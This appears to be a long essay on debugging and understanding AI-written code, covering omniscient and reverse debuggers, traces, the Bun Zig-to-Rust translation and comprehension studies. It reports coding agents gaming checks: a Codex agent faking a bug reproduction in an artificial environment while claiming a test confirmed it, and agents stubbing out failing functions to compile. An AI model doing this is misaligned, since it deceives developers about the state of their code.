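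Lewis used the tool to debug an unfamiliar program of about 100 files, which checked other Java programs and had wrongly rejected a legal instruction. Starting from the error message, Lewis followed the values back through a dozen levels to the code responsible. The whole fix took 15 minutes, most of it spent checking that the change did no harm. This is one favorable case from the tool's creator, but it resembles the situation of a developer debugging code that an agent wrote.

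The index takes a lot of memory. Lewis's version could hold about 10 million events, which a busy program could produce in 20 seconds. Lewis suggested discarding the oldest events, leaving trusted code unrecorded, or recording for a shorter time. Any of these can leave the cause of a fault out of the trace, and a developer who has not read the code has little basis for deciding which parts to trust. Modern computers can address far more memory, so the limit is now much higher, but recording still slows the program.

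Pothier, Tanter and Piquer (2007) argued that programmers mostly ignored omniscient debuggers because their traces could be huge. Their tool for Java stored the events in a specialized database that could be spread over several machines. Pothier and Tanter (2009) point out that this data is easier to store than most because events arrive almost in time order and never change afterwards.

Pernosco, O'Callahan's commercial service, indexes a run after rr has recorded it. Recording with rr usually slows the program much less than full instrumentation would, and O'Callahan explains that Pernosco then builds the index by spreading the work over many processors. Mozilla's *Debugging Firefox with Pernosco* describes how Mozilla developers record a failure, upload the recording and wait for the service to process it. Staff can also request recordings of some failures in Mozilla's automated tests.

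The developer can click on a value to see where it came from. In *demoing pernosco omniscient debugger* (O'Callahan, 2021), a test fails intermittently because a pointer, which should hold a memory address, is empty. One click on the pointer shows where the empty value came from, so the developer doesn't have to search the code, add log messages and hope that the failure happens again.

The last change to a value is often a copy from somewhere else. *Explaining Dataflow In Pernosco* (O'Callahan, 2019) says the debugger therefore follows a value back through all its copies and lists each one. It stops when it reaches a calculation, an input from outside or a fixed value in the code. If Pernosco could display the checkout's Python variables, clicking on 81 would lead to the multiplication at step 11. The developer would then have to click on the 90 to reach the first discount.

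Developers who prefer print statements can add them to a run that has already finished. *Omniscient Printf Debugging In Pernosco* (O'Callahan, 2019) describes how a developer chooses a line and types an expression, and the debugger looks up its value for every time the line ran. For the order's total at line 8, the results would be 90 and 81. O'Callahan says programs that do a lot of computation are still hard to index, though less so than people assume.

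### Slices and "why" questions

A tool can automate the clicking from one value to the one before it. A step that reads a value depends for its data on the last earlier step that wrote to the same place. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) describes dynamic slicing as starting at the faulty statement and repeatedly following these dependencies backwards to find where its values were set. The result is a dynamic slice, the steps in one run that influenced a given value.

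For the value 81, the slice looks like this if it includes only data:

```
Step  Line
  1     4   checkout(order = {"total": 100})
  4     2       order["total"] = 100 * 90 // 100  ->  90
 11     2       order["total"] = 90 * 90 // 100  ->  81
```

Three of the 14 steps show how the program calculated 81, which is enough to reveal the double discount. This slice leaves out the timeout that led to the second discount, because the program never copied anything from the timeout into the total. To include it, a slicing tool must also follow control dependencies, which link a step to the decisions that made it run. Step 11 ran because the loop started a second round, and the loop did that because the request at step 6 timed out. Following these links adds nearly every step before step 11, so the resulting slice is hardly shorter than the full trace.

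A developer still has to choose a value to slice from. Ko and Myers built the Whyline so that developers could start from what they saw on the screen. The developer runs a Java program until the problem appears, then closes the program. The Whyline reconstructs the program's output from the trace. The developer moves to the moment when the problem appeared, clicks on something that looks wrong and picks a question from a menu.

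Their example is a painting program whose color sliders produced the wrong colors. The developer draws a line, sees that it is black and asks why. The Whyline shows the step that painted the line, then the step that created the color, where the developer can see that the code took the amount of blue from the green slider. The Whyline finds these steps by slicing backwards, but follows each link only when the developer asks for it, so answers are almost immediate and the developer doesn't see the whole slice at once.

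A "why didn't" question is harder to answer because there is no event to start from. The Whyline finds the places in the code that could have produced the missing result and looks for what stopped each one. It first checks whether the event did happen, because developers often misread the screen. If it did not, the cause may be that nothing called the function containing that code, an error made the program skip that part, or a condition was false. If the function that should have made the call did not run either, the tool looks for the reason in the same way.

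A developer could use this reasoning on the shop's passing test to find that line 11 never ran because no request timed out. One who had never thought about timeouts would learn that the code has a separate path for them.

The Whyline does not support "why didn't" questions about particular numbers, because there could be too many possible reasons. The developer could not ask the most natural question about the faulty order, why the total was not 90, and would have to ask why it was 81. Python is also a difficult language for such a tool because programs don't have to declare what kind of value each variable holds, which makes it hard to work out which code could have called a function. Ko and Myers considered recordings of more than a few minutes impractical. Their tool did well in small user studies, but 14 years later O'Callahan still listed explaining why things did not happen as an open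 problem for debuggers.

### Values beside the code

Instead of showing a separate trace, a live display puts the values next to the source code and updates them as the programmer edits. Projection Boxes, one such system, shows them in small panels beside the code. The programmer provides an example input, and the system runs the code on it. With a payment service that fails once, the display for two lines of the checkout might be:

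```
 2   order["total"] = order["total"] * 90 // 100    | 90, 81
 8   gateway.charge(order["total"])                 | 90, 81
```

The panels are easier to connect with the code than a trace is, and the second value on line 2 is a strong hint that something is wrong. But they do not show whether the program made the first charge before or after the second discount. Rein, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating a Cross-Cutting Perspective on Run-Time Behavior into a Live Programming Environment*, see this as the main weakness of such displays in larger programs. The programmer has to work out the order of events mentally, which requires knowing the code well.

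Rein and colleagues give the example of an animation of bouncing atoms. A display beside one function shows a repeating pattern of one fixed value followed by two apparently random ones. The programmers can see only one place that calls the function, so the pattern makes no sense to them. The researchers added a list of function calls next to the code, which shows that the values came from three different paths through the program. Programmers can limit the list to the parts of the program that interest them and jump from a value to the matching call.

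The usefulness of a live display depends on its example input. With the stand-in from the shop's test, the panels would show 90 once on each line, and the code would look correct.

### When the trace is too long to read

The checkout trace has 14 lines, but a real one could have millions. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel estimate the size for a Python program that runs for two seconds, executes a million lines per second and produces a kilobyte of trace data for each line:

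1,000,000 lines per second × 2 seconds × 1 kB per line = 2 GB

Standard tools can search about a gigabyte per second, so a simple search would take about as long as the original run. These figures are unmeasured estimates, and they leave out how much the recording would slow the program. Even so, a person reading one line per second would need 23 days to read the whole trace.

They restrict the proposal to what they call human scale: scripts for personal use, research prototypes by small teams and students' assignments. These programs rarely exceed a few thousand lines of code or run for more than a few seconds. The proposal also excludes programs that use multiple threads or run across several machines. A trace of the shop's server would be far too large, since an hour at the same rate would produce 3.6 terabytes. But a single test of the checkout would easily be small enough to trace, and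 developers could trace the tests that an agent writes even when they can't trace the finished product.

To keep traces of this size readable, they suggest letting people fold away function calls and loop iterations, as the checkout listing does with the charge function. They would also add bookmarks, a miniature overview for scrolling, and searches that use the program's structure, such as finding the first iteration of a loop in which a variable became empty. Zheng and colleagues condense their traces automatically by merging related events, which in one test reduced 521 events to 37.

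Other researchers have built query languages for recorded runs. *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior* (Wang and LaToza, 2025) names two, Expositor and Time-Traveling Queries, and reports that queries can express many of the questions developers commonly ask. Lewis thought a person could look through a trace of about 10,000 events but would need to search a longer one. In one demonstration, a sorting program sometimes left the first two items in the wrong order. A search for every call involving both items returned four results, one of which led quickly to the fault.

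Folding and searching make a long trace manageable, but they bring back part of the problem the tracer was meant to solve. Lewis could write a good query because the fault was already visible. A developer who does not know of a fault has to guess what to search for, much as they would guess where to put a breakpoint. Folding requires less knowledge, but it can hide the important step. If the shop's developer folded each round of the loop into a single line, the second discount would be hidden. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel believe these features would help a great deal, but they have not yet tested them with users.

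Comparing two traces requires less guessing. The passing test and the faulty order run the same lines with the same values until step 6, where one request succeeds and the other times out. A tool that lined up the two runs could take the developer straight to that step, and everything after it would be behavior the test never covered. Researchers have compared traces this way for decades, but O'Callahan says developers still lack good tools for doing it on programs of realistic size.

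## Four views on how to establish what AI-written code does

Developers disagree about whether recordings and traces are the right way to find out what AI-written code does. Some want people to watch the code run, while others would have a coding agent search the recording and report what it finds. Many think reading, testing or mathematical proof can show what the code does without a recording. A few think nobody needs to understand the code as long as agents can repair it. People often combine these views.

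### People should watch the code run

O'Callahan's remark that powerful debuggers are popular with people who have a lot of code they don't understand also applies to developers who accept code from agents. An engineer at a browser company works on millions of lines of code that other people wrote. The shop's developer is in much the same position with a checkout that an agent wrote last month, but is worse off because no person ever understood the code, so there is no author to ask.

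Mark Williamson, the chief technology officer of Undo, makes a similar comparison in SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging*. A legacy code base is old code that a team has inherited and often hesitates to change. Williamson says it no longer takes 30 years and a thousand people to make one, because "You can vibe it now." Vibe coding means accepting an AI's code more or less unread.

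LaToza expects programmers to write less code and do more work to understand it. In one of his examples, two less experienced developers spent 10 and 12 minutes reading a function and could describe it only step by step. An experienced developer took about a minute to say, "Well, this is just updating a cache" (a store of results kept for reuse). Developers who accept code from an agent need another way to get that kind of knowledge.

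One way to establish what AI-written code does is to watch it run. Williamson defines debugging as the quest to understand what a program is doing and why that differs from what the developer expected, and says it begins as soon as someone types the first code. By that definition, it makes sense to debug code with no known fault. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel likewise intend their tracer for exploring unfamiliar code, whether or not it is faulty.

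Undo argues that the need is growing. Greg Law, its chief executive, writes in *Why coding agents aren't delivering the promised gains for engineering* (2026) that engineers struggle to understand and fix code that AI produces in minutes. Undo also commissioned a survey which, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Because Undo sells a remedy for these problems, its claims alone are not enough evidence that they exist.

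Watching a run also leaves many questions unanswered. In LaToza's list of questions that developers found hard to answer, questions about the reasons behind code came up most often (42 times, compared with 26 for debugging). A trace of the checkout shows that the discount ran inside the loop, but not whether anyone meant to put it there, and if an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody who knows.

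If this view is right, developers who watch AI-written code run should predict its behavior better and change it more safely than developers who spend the same time reading it. Demand for these debuggers should also rise as agents write more code.

### An agent should search the recording and report back

Undo and Replay now also sell their recorders as tools for coding agents. In Undo's press release, Law argues that "AI agents don't have an intelligence problem, they have a context problem." A model can infer from the shop's code that a request might time out, but it has to guess whether one did during the faulty order.

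Undo argues that AI agents' guesses about how a program behaved are often confident and wrong, and that waiting for a smarter model won't help, because the missing facts are not in the source code. Brian Hackett of Replay makes the same case in *An end to buggy web apps*. He says agents guess and make mistakes when they don't know how an application behaved, and that having this information lets them test their theories and stay on track.

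Undo's product uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which an outside tool, such as a debugger, offers its functions to a language model. If it could display the checkout's Python variables, an agent might investigate the faulty order like this:

1. It asks where the 81 came from. The tool returns line 2, on the second attempt.
2. It asks where the 90 before that came from. The tool returns line 2 again, on the first attempt.
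3. It asks what the checkout did in between. The tool returns the timeout.

The agent then reports that the program discounted the order twice because of the retry. It also bookmarks both discounts in the recording so that the developer can jump to them and check the explanation.

This arrangement might remove the trouble of learning and using reverse debuggers, which long kept them a last resort. Williamson points out that language models readily use tools and don't share people's reluctance to learn new ones. Developers like print statements partly because adding one is still programming and doesn't interrupt their train of thought the way opening a debugger does. With an agent, they can ask for a recording in the same conversation where they asked for the code.

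However, Undo's own design suggests that agents not only lack facts but also have weaknesses in how they investigate, which more information does not fix. The company gives them no breakpoints and no way to run a recording forwards, because it found that they set too many breakpoints, lost track of the investigation, and relied too much on stepping forwards. It also starts a second agent to challenge the first one's conclusion, since agents tend to stop at the first plausible explanation.

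People also need a way to check an agent's report. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking the coding agent Codex in 2025 to find which change had introduced a fault in a user interface. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. But when Luu tried to reproduce the fault by hand, he found that the agent had faked it by building an artificial browser environment. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver.

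A recording of the real program would be better evidence than that video, because a developer could replay it and inspect any value. But if the agent had recorded its artificial environment, the recording would have accurately shown the wrong program. Someone other than the agent has to check that the recording comes from the real program.

Undo and Replay differ on how much of the work a person should do. Undo writes that "An AI can't be accountable for what it ships; only a human can," and says recordings let engineers review agents' code and take responsibility for it. Williamson also describes language models as assistants that help mainly by sifting through data and taking over tedious tasks. Hackett, by contrast, says it is already possible to automatically detect and fix every bug that people encounter on the web, given a modern coding agent, enough information to see each bug and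 trace its cause, and software to connect the parts.

Hackett says a reverse debugger offers "perfect observability," meaning it can answer every question about how an application behaved. Deciding whether something is a bug also requires knowing how the application should have behaved, and some of those rules may exist only in somebody's head. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said some of the reasons behind code are passed on only by word of mouth, so a model cannot find them.

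Both companies publish results in their own favor. If their explanation is right, the same agent should find and fix more faults with a recording than without one, especially when the cause is far from the symptom, and this advantage should persist as models improve. If a stronger model does just as well without the recording, limited intelligence was a large part of the problem.

### Reading, tests and proof are enough

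In a code review, someone reads a change before the team accepts it. The reader can think about runs that haven't happened yet, which a recording can't show. The shop had to wait for a real timeout before it could record a faulty order, but a reviewer could have questioned line 6 on the day the agent wrote it. Reviewers may also notice problems that have no effect on a run, such as duplicated code that will make the next change harder.

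The obvious difficulty with reviewing AI-written code is the amount of it. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees suggested moving review closer to the developer's intentions, with earlier checks and summaries of what a change means. They also wanted a person to remain accountable for the result. A second language model could read the code instead, but people would then have to decide how far to trust it.

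Testing requires less reading. Zilberfeld (2026), in *How to Debug AI-Generated Code (and Code You Didn’t Write)*, recommends it for developers who face a bug in code that they barely looked at when an AI generated it. Zilberfeld, who sells testing courses, starts by asking whether the behavior is really a bug. That can be hard to establish for AI-written code, because "the prompt is gone, and the intent is gone." Once developers know what the code should do, Zilberfeld has them write the smallest test that fails because the code doesn't do it.

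The shop's developer knows that an order of 100 should cost 90. A test of the discount function alone would pass, so the fault must be somewhere else. Zilberfeld suggests continuing in this way, ruling out one part of the program after another, until a test fails. For the checkout, that test might look like this:

```
class TimesOutOnce:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = 0

    def charge(self, amount):
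        self.calls += 1
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise TimeoutError

def test_discount_after_timeout():
    order = {"total": 100}
    assert checkout(order, TimesOutOnce()) == 90
```

The stand-in for the payment service times out on the first request and accepts the second. With the original code, the checkout returns 81 and the test fails. If the developer moves line 6 above the loop, the test passes.

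The developer can keep this test and run it after every later change, including changes that agents make. A recording of the faulty order can't check later changes, because it covers only one run of one version of the program. But the developer had to think of a timeout before writing the test, and a recording would have shown the timeout to someone who hadn't thought of it. Zilberfeld accepts that some bugs will take breakpoints, print statements and logs to find, so developers who use the method still need to watch programs run.

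A machine-checked proof covers every case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone chose. A person writes a precise rule for the program, a person or a model writes a proof that the code always obeys it, and a simple program called a proof checker verifies every step.

For the checkout, let *T* be the original total and *a*ₖ the amount the program charges after *k* timeouts. The shop wants the same discounted price however many requests time out:

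*a*ₖ = ⌊0.9*T*⌋ for every *T*, and for *k* = 0, 1 and 2

The brackets mean that the program drops any remainder. But line 2 runs again on every attempt, so the code calculates each amount from the one before it:

*a*ₖ₊₁ = ⌊0.9*a*ₖ⌋

With *T* = 100, the rule requires 90 after one timeout, but the code gives 81, so nobody could prove that the original code obeys the rule. A failed attempt would probably reveal the second discount, even if nobody had seen a faulty order. A proof for the corrected code would cover every possible total.

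Proof suits AI-written code because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or the code. An agent can make any number of attempts, since the checker accepts only a valid proof. The developer then has to understand the rule, which here is one line, but doesn't have to read the code.

But somebody has to think of the right rules. Suppose the payment service takes the money and the request times out before the reply arrives. The checkout will try again and charge the customer twice, and a rule about the amount of each charge would not prevent this. A proof that it never happens would depend on how the payment service, which belongs to another company, handles repeated requests. Many programs also have no precise description of what they should do, and writing one could take longer than writing the program.

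Programmers already rely on a limited kind of automatic proof. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can reject a program that breaks certain rules. Williamson says these checks give language models useful guardrails, even in older languages such as C and C++. Rust's stricter rules prevent many common mistakes in handling memory.

Supporters of these methods would expect that review, good tests or a strict compiler can catch most serious faults in AI-written code. Recordings would then be useful for a few difficult cases, as they were before AI.

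### How Sumner checked a million lines

Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun is a large-scale example of this approach. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory-management mistakes caused persistent leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies working at a time. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a model it had not yet released. At public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

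The change added slightly more than a million lines. To read all of them in 11 days, Sumner would have needed to read more than a line per second, day and night. He relied on several checks instead:

| Check | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Translation rules | A guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust, and a list of how long each piece of data must stay in memory |
| AI review | At least two separate copies of Claude for each change, with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong |
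| Compiler | About 16,000 errors for the agents to fix |
| Tests | Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks, on six platforms |
| Human reading | Sumner's side-by-side comparison of much of the Zig and Rust code |

The AI reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and they caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library and freed it before the library used it. The library would have used the freed memory, then freed it a second time.

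Sumner also had to watch for agents that met a goal without doing the work. When he asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Before accepting the translation, he checked that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't turned any off.

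The tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun itself used, so they could check both versions. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on every platform.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line updated a list inside a check of a kind that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. The update was left out too, so a feature for web developers stopped working in that version, though it still worked in the one Bun's own developers use for debugging.

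After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. The fuzzing has run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. None of the checks Sumner lists involved a reverse debugger or a full trace, but many involved running the program. His example is therefore better evidence for preferring tests to recordings than for preferring reading code to running it.

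In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) finds the reliance on tests unconvincing. Bun had the same tests when it was written in Zig, yet Sumner says that version was full of annoying bugs. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Kelley asks. He argues that teams remove bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them. Kelley leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner before the translation, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

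The objection is correct that passing the tests could not show that Bun was free of bugs. But Sumner only needed evidence that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier to get. The old code and its tests were good guides to this, though the 19 faults show that they were incomplete. The shop's developer has no earlier version of the checkout to compare with, and only one test, which never includes a timeout.

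Later events support Sumner's view. Anthropic began using the new Bun in Claude Code in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the new version in his own copy of Claude Code in July and noted that it was running on millions of devices. The first stable release came later that summer.

### Nobody needs to understand the code

Some developers already repair AI-written code without understanding it. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that when people cannot understand the code behind a bug, "we let AI inspect it." The interviewee asks an agent to analyze and fix the bug, then runs regression tests to check that what worked before still works.

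Another interviewee compared the change to the arrival of compilers. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing machine code. "AI will be the same thing," this person said. The interviewee expects teams to stop maintaining particular pieces of code and instead keep the specifications and tests, having an AI write the program again when, for example, newer libraries become available. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software.

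The Bun translation encouraged people who hold this view. Willison quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could be translated into almost any language within "a week or two" and that Rust was therefore expendable. He also quotes another developer, Paul Dix, who acknowledges that the agents had the old version to compare with but thinks the result is more impressive than this objection implies. Dix believes an AI can produce highly complex software and keep refining it "until it just works" if people direct it properly and build a system for verifying the software.

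LaToza's slides include an older argument for this view. Since the 1970s, programmers have hidden the details of one part of a program from the people who work on the others. A library's users need to know what it accepts and returns, but usually not how it works inside. Modern programs consist largely of library code that the programs' own developers have never read, and treating an agent's code the same way would extend a practice that has worked well.

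LaToza also lists reasons why the habit sometimes fails. Details that a library is supposed to hide can still matter, particularly for speed, and parts of a program may affect one another in unexpected ways. He cites Hyrum's law, which holds that if software has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised. So a regenerated program could pass all its tests and still break something that customers relied on.

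LaToza thinks it is a mistake to trust a language model's code as much as an established library, because the model makes more errors. Comparing an agent to a compiler has a similar weakness. A compiler translates a precise program according to fixed rules, so its makers can say exactly what a correct result is. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language that may leave out details, such as how to handle a timeout, and the agent might fill them in differently each time.

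The shop example shows how much depends on the tests. Suppose the developer tells an agent that some orders cost 81, then runs the existing test after the agent's repair. That test passed before the repair, so it would pass afterwards even if the agent had changed nothing relevant. The developer would need a test that failed before the repair, as Zilberfeld advises, and someone would have to judge whether it was the right test. An agent could write that test, but Luu's agent also said it had confirmed its answer with a test.

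Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 people who build coding agents, and 53.9% rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. More of them, 67.1%, rated regenerating code as effective. The respondents know the technology well and might be expected to favor it, but their ratings are opinions, and current agents may already be better than the ones they had in mind.

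If people don't need to understand the code, teams that leave diagnosis to agents should have no more failures than teams that study theirs, and should find it no harder to make changes a year later. Comprehension debt would then be like a programmer's ignorance of machine code, which rarely causes problems.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about how much risk a team should accept, which evidence alone cannot settle. A bank and someone writing a script for personal use could reasonably choose differently. But the four views also make conflicting assumptions about matters of fact:

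- Whether developers actually lack an understanding of the code they accept. If review and testing already give them enough, they have little reason to study recordings.
- Whether reverse debuggers and traces give people that understanding. Even if developers need it, they might get it faster by reading the code or asking an agent to explain it.
- Whether coding agents find and fix more faults when they can inspect a run. Undo and Replay expect a lasting benefit, while someone who trusts agents with tests alone would expect a small one that shrinks as models improve.
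- Whether a recording can show the person responsible for AI-written code enough to justify approving it, given that it covers only one run.

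## Do developers understand the code they accept?

People who want developers to watch AI-written code as it runs assume that the developers don't already understand it. Nobody knows every detail of even their own hand-written programs, so the important question is how much less people understand code that a model wrote. Researchers had hardly tested this before 2026. An earlier review covered 95 experiments on code comprehension, and none appears to have measured how well people understood their own code.

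### Finding planted faults

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports the most direct test of whether developers understand the code they accept. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers with at least basic knowledge of Java. The experiment used three small tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another by chatting with a language model, and only read the description of the third.

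The researchers first told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so nobody had a reason to study the code unusually closely. Both solutions had to pass a set of tests. An experimenter then planted four faults in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. The faults were small changes that still let the program compile, such as an off-by-one number, a reversed condition or a minus in place of a plus. In the checkout, for example, changing `range(3)` on line 5 to `range(2)` would make the program give up after two attempts. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

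| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked lines that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants finished about 20% faster with self-written code than with code they had produced using AI, and they found 11% more faults. The absolute difference in faults was small. Together they found 124 of 140 faults with self-written code and 112 with AI-produced code, or about one more fault for every three people.

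The estimated times come from a statistical model that accounts for the task, the task order and each person's experience. Participants took an estimated 21.7% less time to find a fault in code they had written themselves than in code they had written with AI. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.043). The plausible range for the saving is 1% to 38%, so the experiment gives fair evidence of a gap but only a rough idea of its size. There is much stronger evidence that participants found faults faster in code they had produced with AI than in code they had never seen, taking 52.3% less time per fault (*p* < 0.001).

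Using the model also cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. This saving of about ten minutes far outweighs the 30 seconds participants lost when they had to search the code. But they also missed more faults, and a single missed fault in a real shop could easily take up more than ten minutes.

The average covers participants who used the chat in very different ways. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each final solution came from the model's replies, and how much of the task description the participant had copied into prompts. People who did more of either took longer to find faults, and doing both slowed them more than the two separate effects would predict (*p* = 0.002). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it rests on one session per participant. Still, someone who pastes in the task and keeps the answer works much as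 the shop's developer did with a coding agent.

The researchers used a modest model, Qwen3-32B, which they ran on their own hardware to protect participants' data. They turned off its reasoning mode to get faster replies. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants who got that task had to work out what was wrong. A current coding agent would probably solve all three tasks immediately, which would give people less reason to look at the code. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could widen the gap for this reason, or narrow it by writing code closer to what developers expect.

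### Larger gaps on quizzes

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers who were learning a new tool. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once, and they had to build two features with it. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All the participants knew that a quiz would follow.

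The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67% (*p* = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that fixing those errors taught them how the library fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic sells coding agents, so this result runs against its commercial interest. But the quiz mainly tested whether people had learned to use the Trio library. An experienced developer who already knew Trio might accept the same code from an assistant and understand it well.

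In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so these students had to write most of the code or adapt the snippets themselves. Just after submitting their code, each student answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the pieces of code that the questions contained.

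| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the question with two pieces of code, so the agent group could barely recognize their own programs. They were also much worse than the chatbot group at saying what a piece of code was for, but they predicted the effects of a change about as well.

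That last result matters because predicting what a program will do is closer to what a developer needs than recognizing its text. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their page behaves. The first explanation seems weak, since the chatbot group found these questions harder than the ones about purpose. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference, because each student answered at most three of these questions.

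Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features to their own program with only the chatbot to help, and they did about equally well overall. Students who had used the agent started with more complete code but knew it less well. The researchers estimate that the better start raised their scores by about 18 percentage points and the weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. This result could lend some support to the view that understanding is unnecessary, because the agent group was no worse at the practical task, even without the agent.

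### No clear gap in existing programs

The studies above had people write new code. Two other experiments used existing programs, and neither found that AI made much difference to average comprehension.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a 3,818-line portion of a web application. Each student worked without AI first and then added a similar feature with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the program with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.59). However, they had already spent half an hour in the same program before using Copilot, which should have raised their scores and may have hidden some harm to their understanding.

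In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students the code for an online shop, which had 247 files, and asked them to let new customers register. This required changes to at least five files. Some students could use ChatGPT, while the others could use only ordinary web pages. The researchers then had them sketch how the parts fitted together and answer questions about the details. Students with ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1 on average, and those without it scored 0.62.

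These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Individual scores in the second experiment varied so much that 21 people were too few to rule out a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. Both experiments also asked largely about code that neither group had written, which developers don't fully understand at first whether or not they use AI. Qiao's students got only about half the points even without AI, so their scores had less room to fall when they used Copilot.

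In the Alakmeh experiment's second task, all 21 students had to add a login feature without AI or the web. Only three completed it, one from the AI group and two from the other. The task was evidently too hard for most of them, so the results are weak evidence of how AI had affected their understanding.

### People who check understand more

How people use an AI tool may matter more than the tool's average effect, because in several of these studies people who used the same tool differed widely in how much they understood.

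Qiao and colleagues split their students into two groups by how well they understood the program after using Copilot. The stronger group switched from writing code to reviewing it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 for the weaker group. The weaker group spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, about three times the stronger group's share. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored only 5 of 15 points for comprehension.

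Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. Four people who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had the assistant generate their code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. In the Balepur experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78%, while those who let edits through by sending the next prompt scored 62%.

Checking the code probably produces some understanding, but the students weren't randomly assigned to these habits, and more capable programmers may be more inclined to check. The students who went through the edits file by file had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment began. Some of the groups are also very small, and adding a third person to a group of two could change its average substantially.

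Alakmeh and colleagues make the strongest claim about habits. They sorted students into three types by reliance on AI. The eight "AI-steered" students, who depended on AI to understand the system or plan the change, scored 0.36 for comprehension, about half the score of everyone else. However, the researchers used the same sketches and answers to assign students to types and to compare the types, so part of the gap comes from the method. Three of the eight worked without AI during the experiment, so the label describes how dependent they seemed to be in general, not only what they did that day.

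Four of the five AI-steered students with access to ChatGPT completed the first task, so a manager who looked only at finished work would have seen no sign of a problem. Oertel and colleagues likewise found no obvious difference in how people checked AI-written code and their own before submitting it. Participants ran the programs and the tests about as often for both, although they had saved ten minutes they could have spent checking the AI-written solutions. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one said that once the tests passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self."

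### Diaries, interviews and a survey

Experiments last a few hours, whereas comprehension debt is supposed to build up over weeks or years. The best record of a longer period comes from Ahmad, who analyzed 621 diary entries that students wrote during an eight-week project. He describes four ways in which they built up the debt:

- They accepted code without knowing why it worked.
- They asked a model for code without showing it the rest of the program, then struggled to make the result fit.
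- They relied on AI for so long that they stopped reading documentation and working through errors themselves.
- They failed to notice mistakes because they didn't know enough to recognize them.

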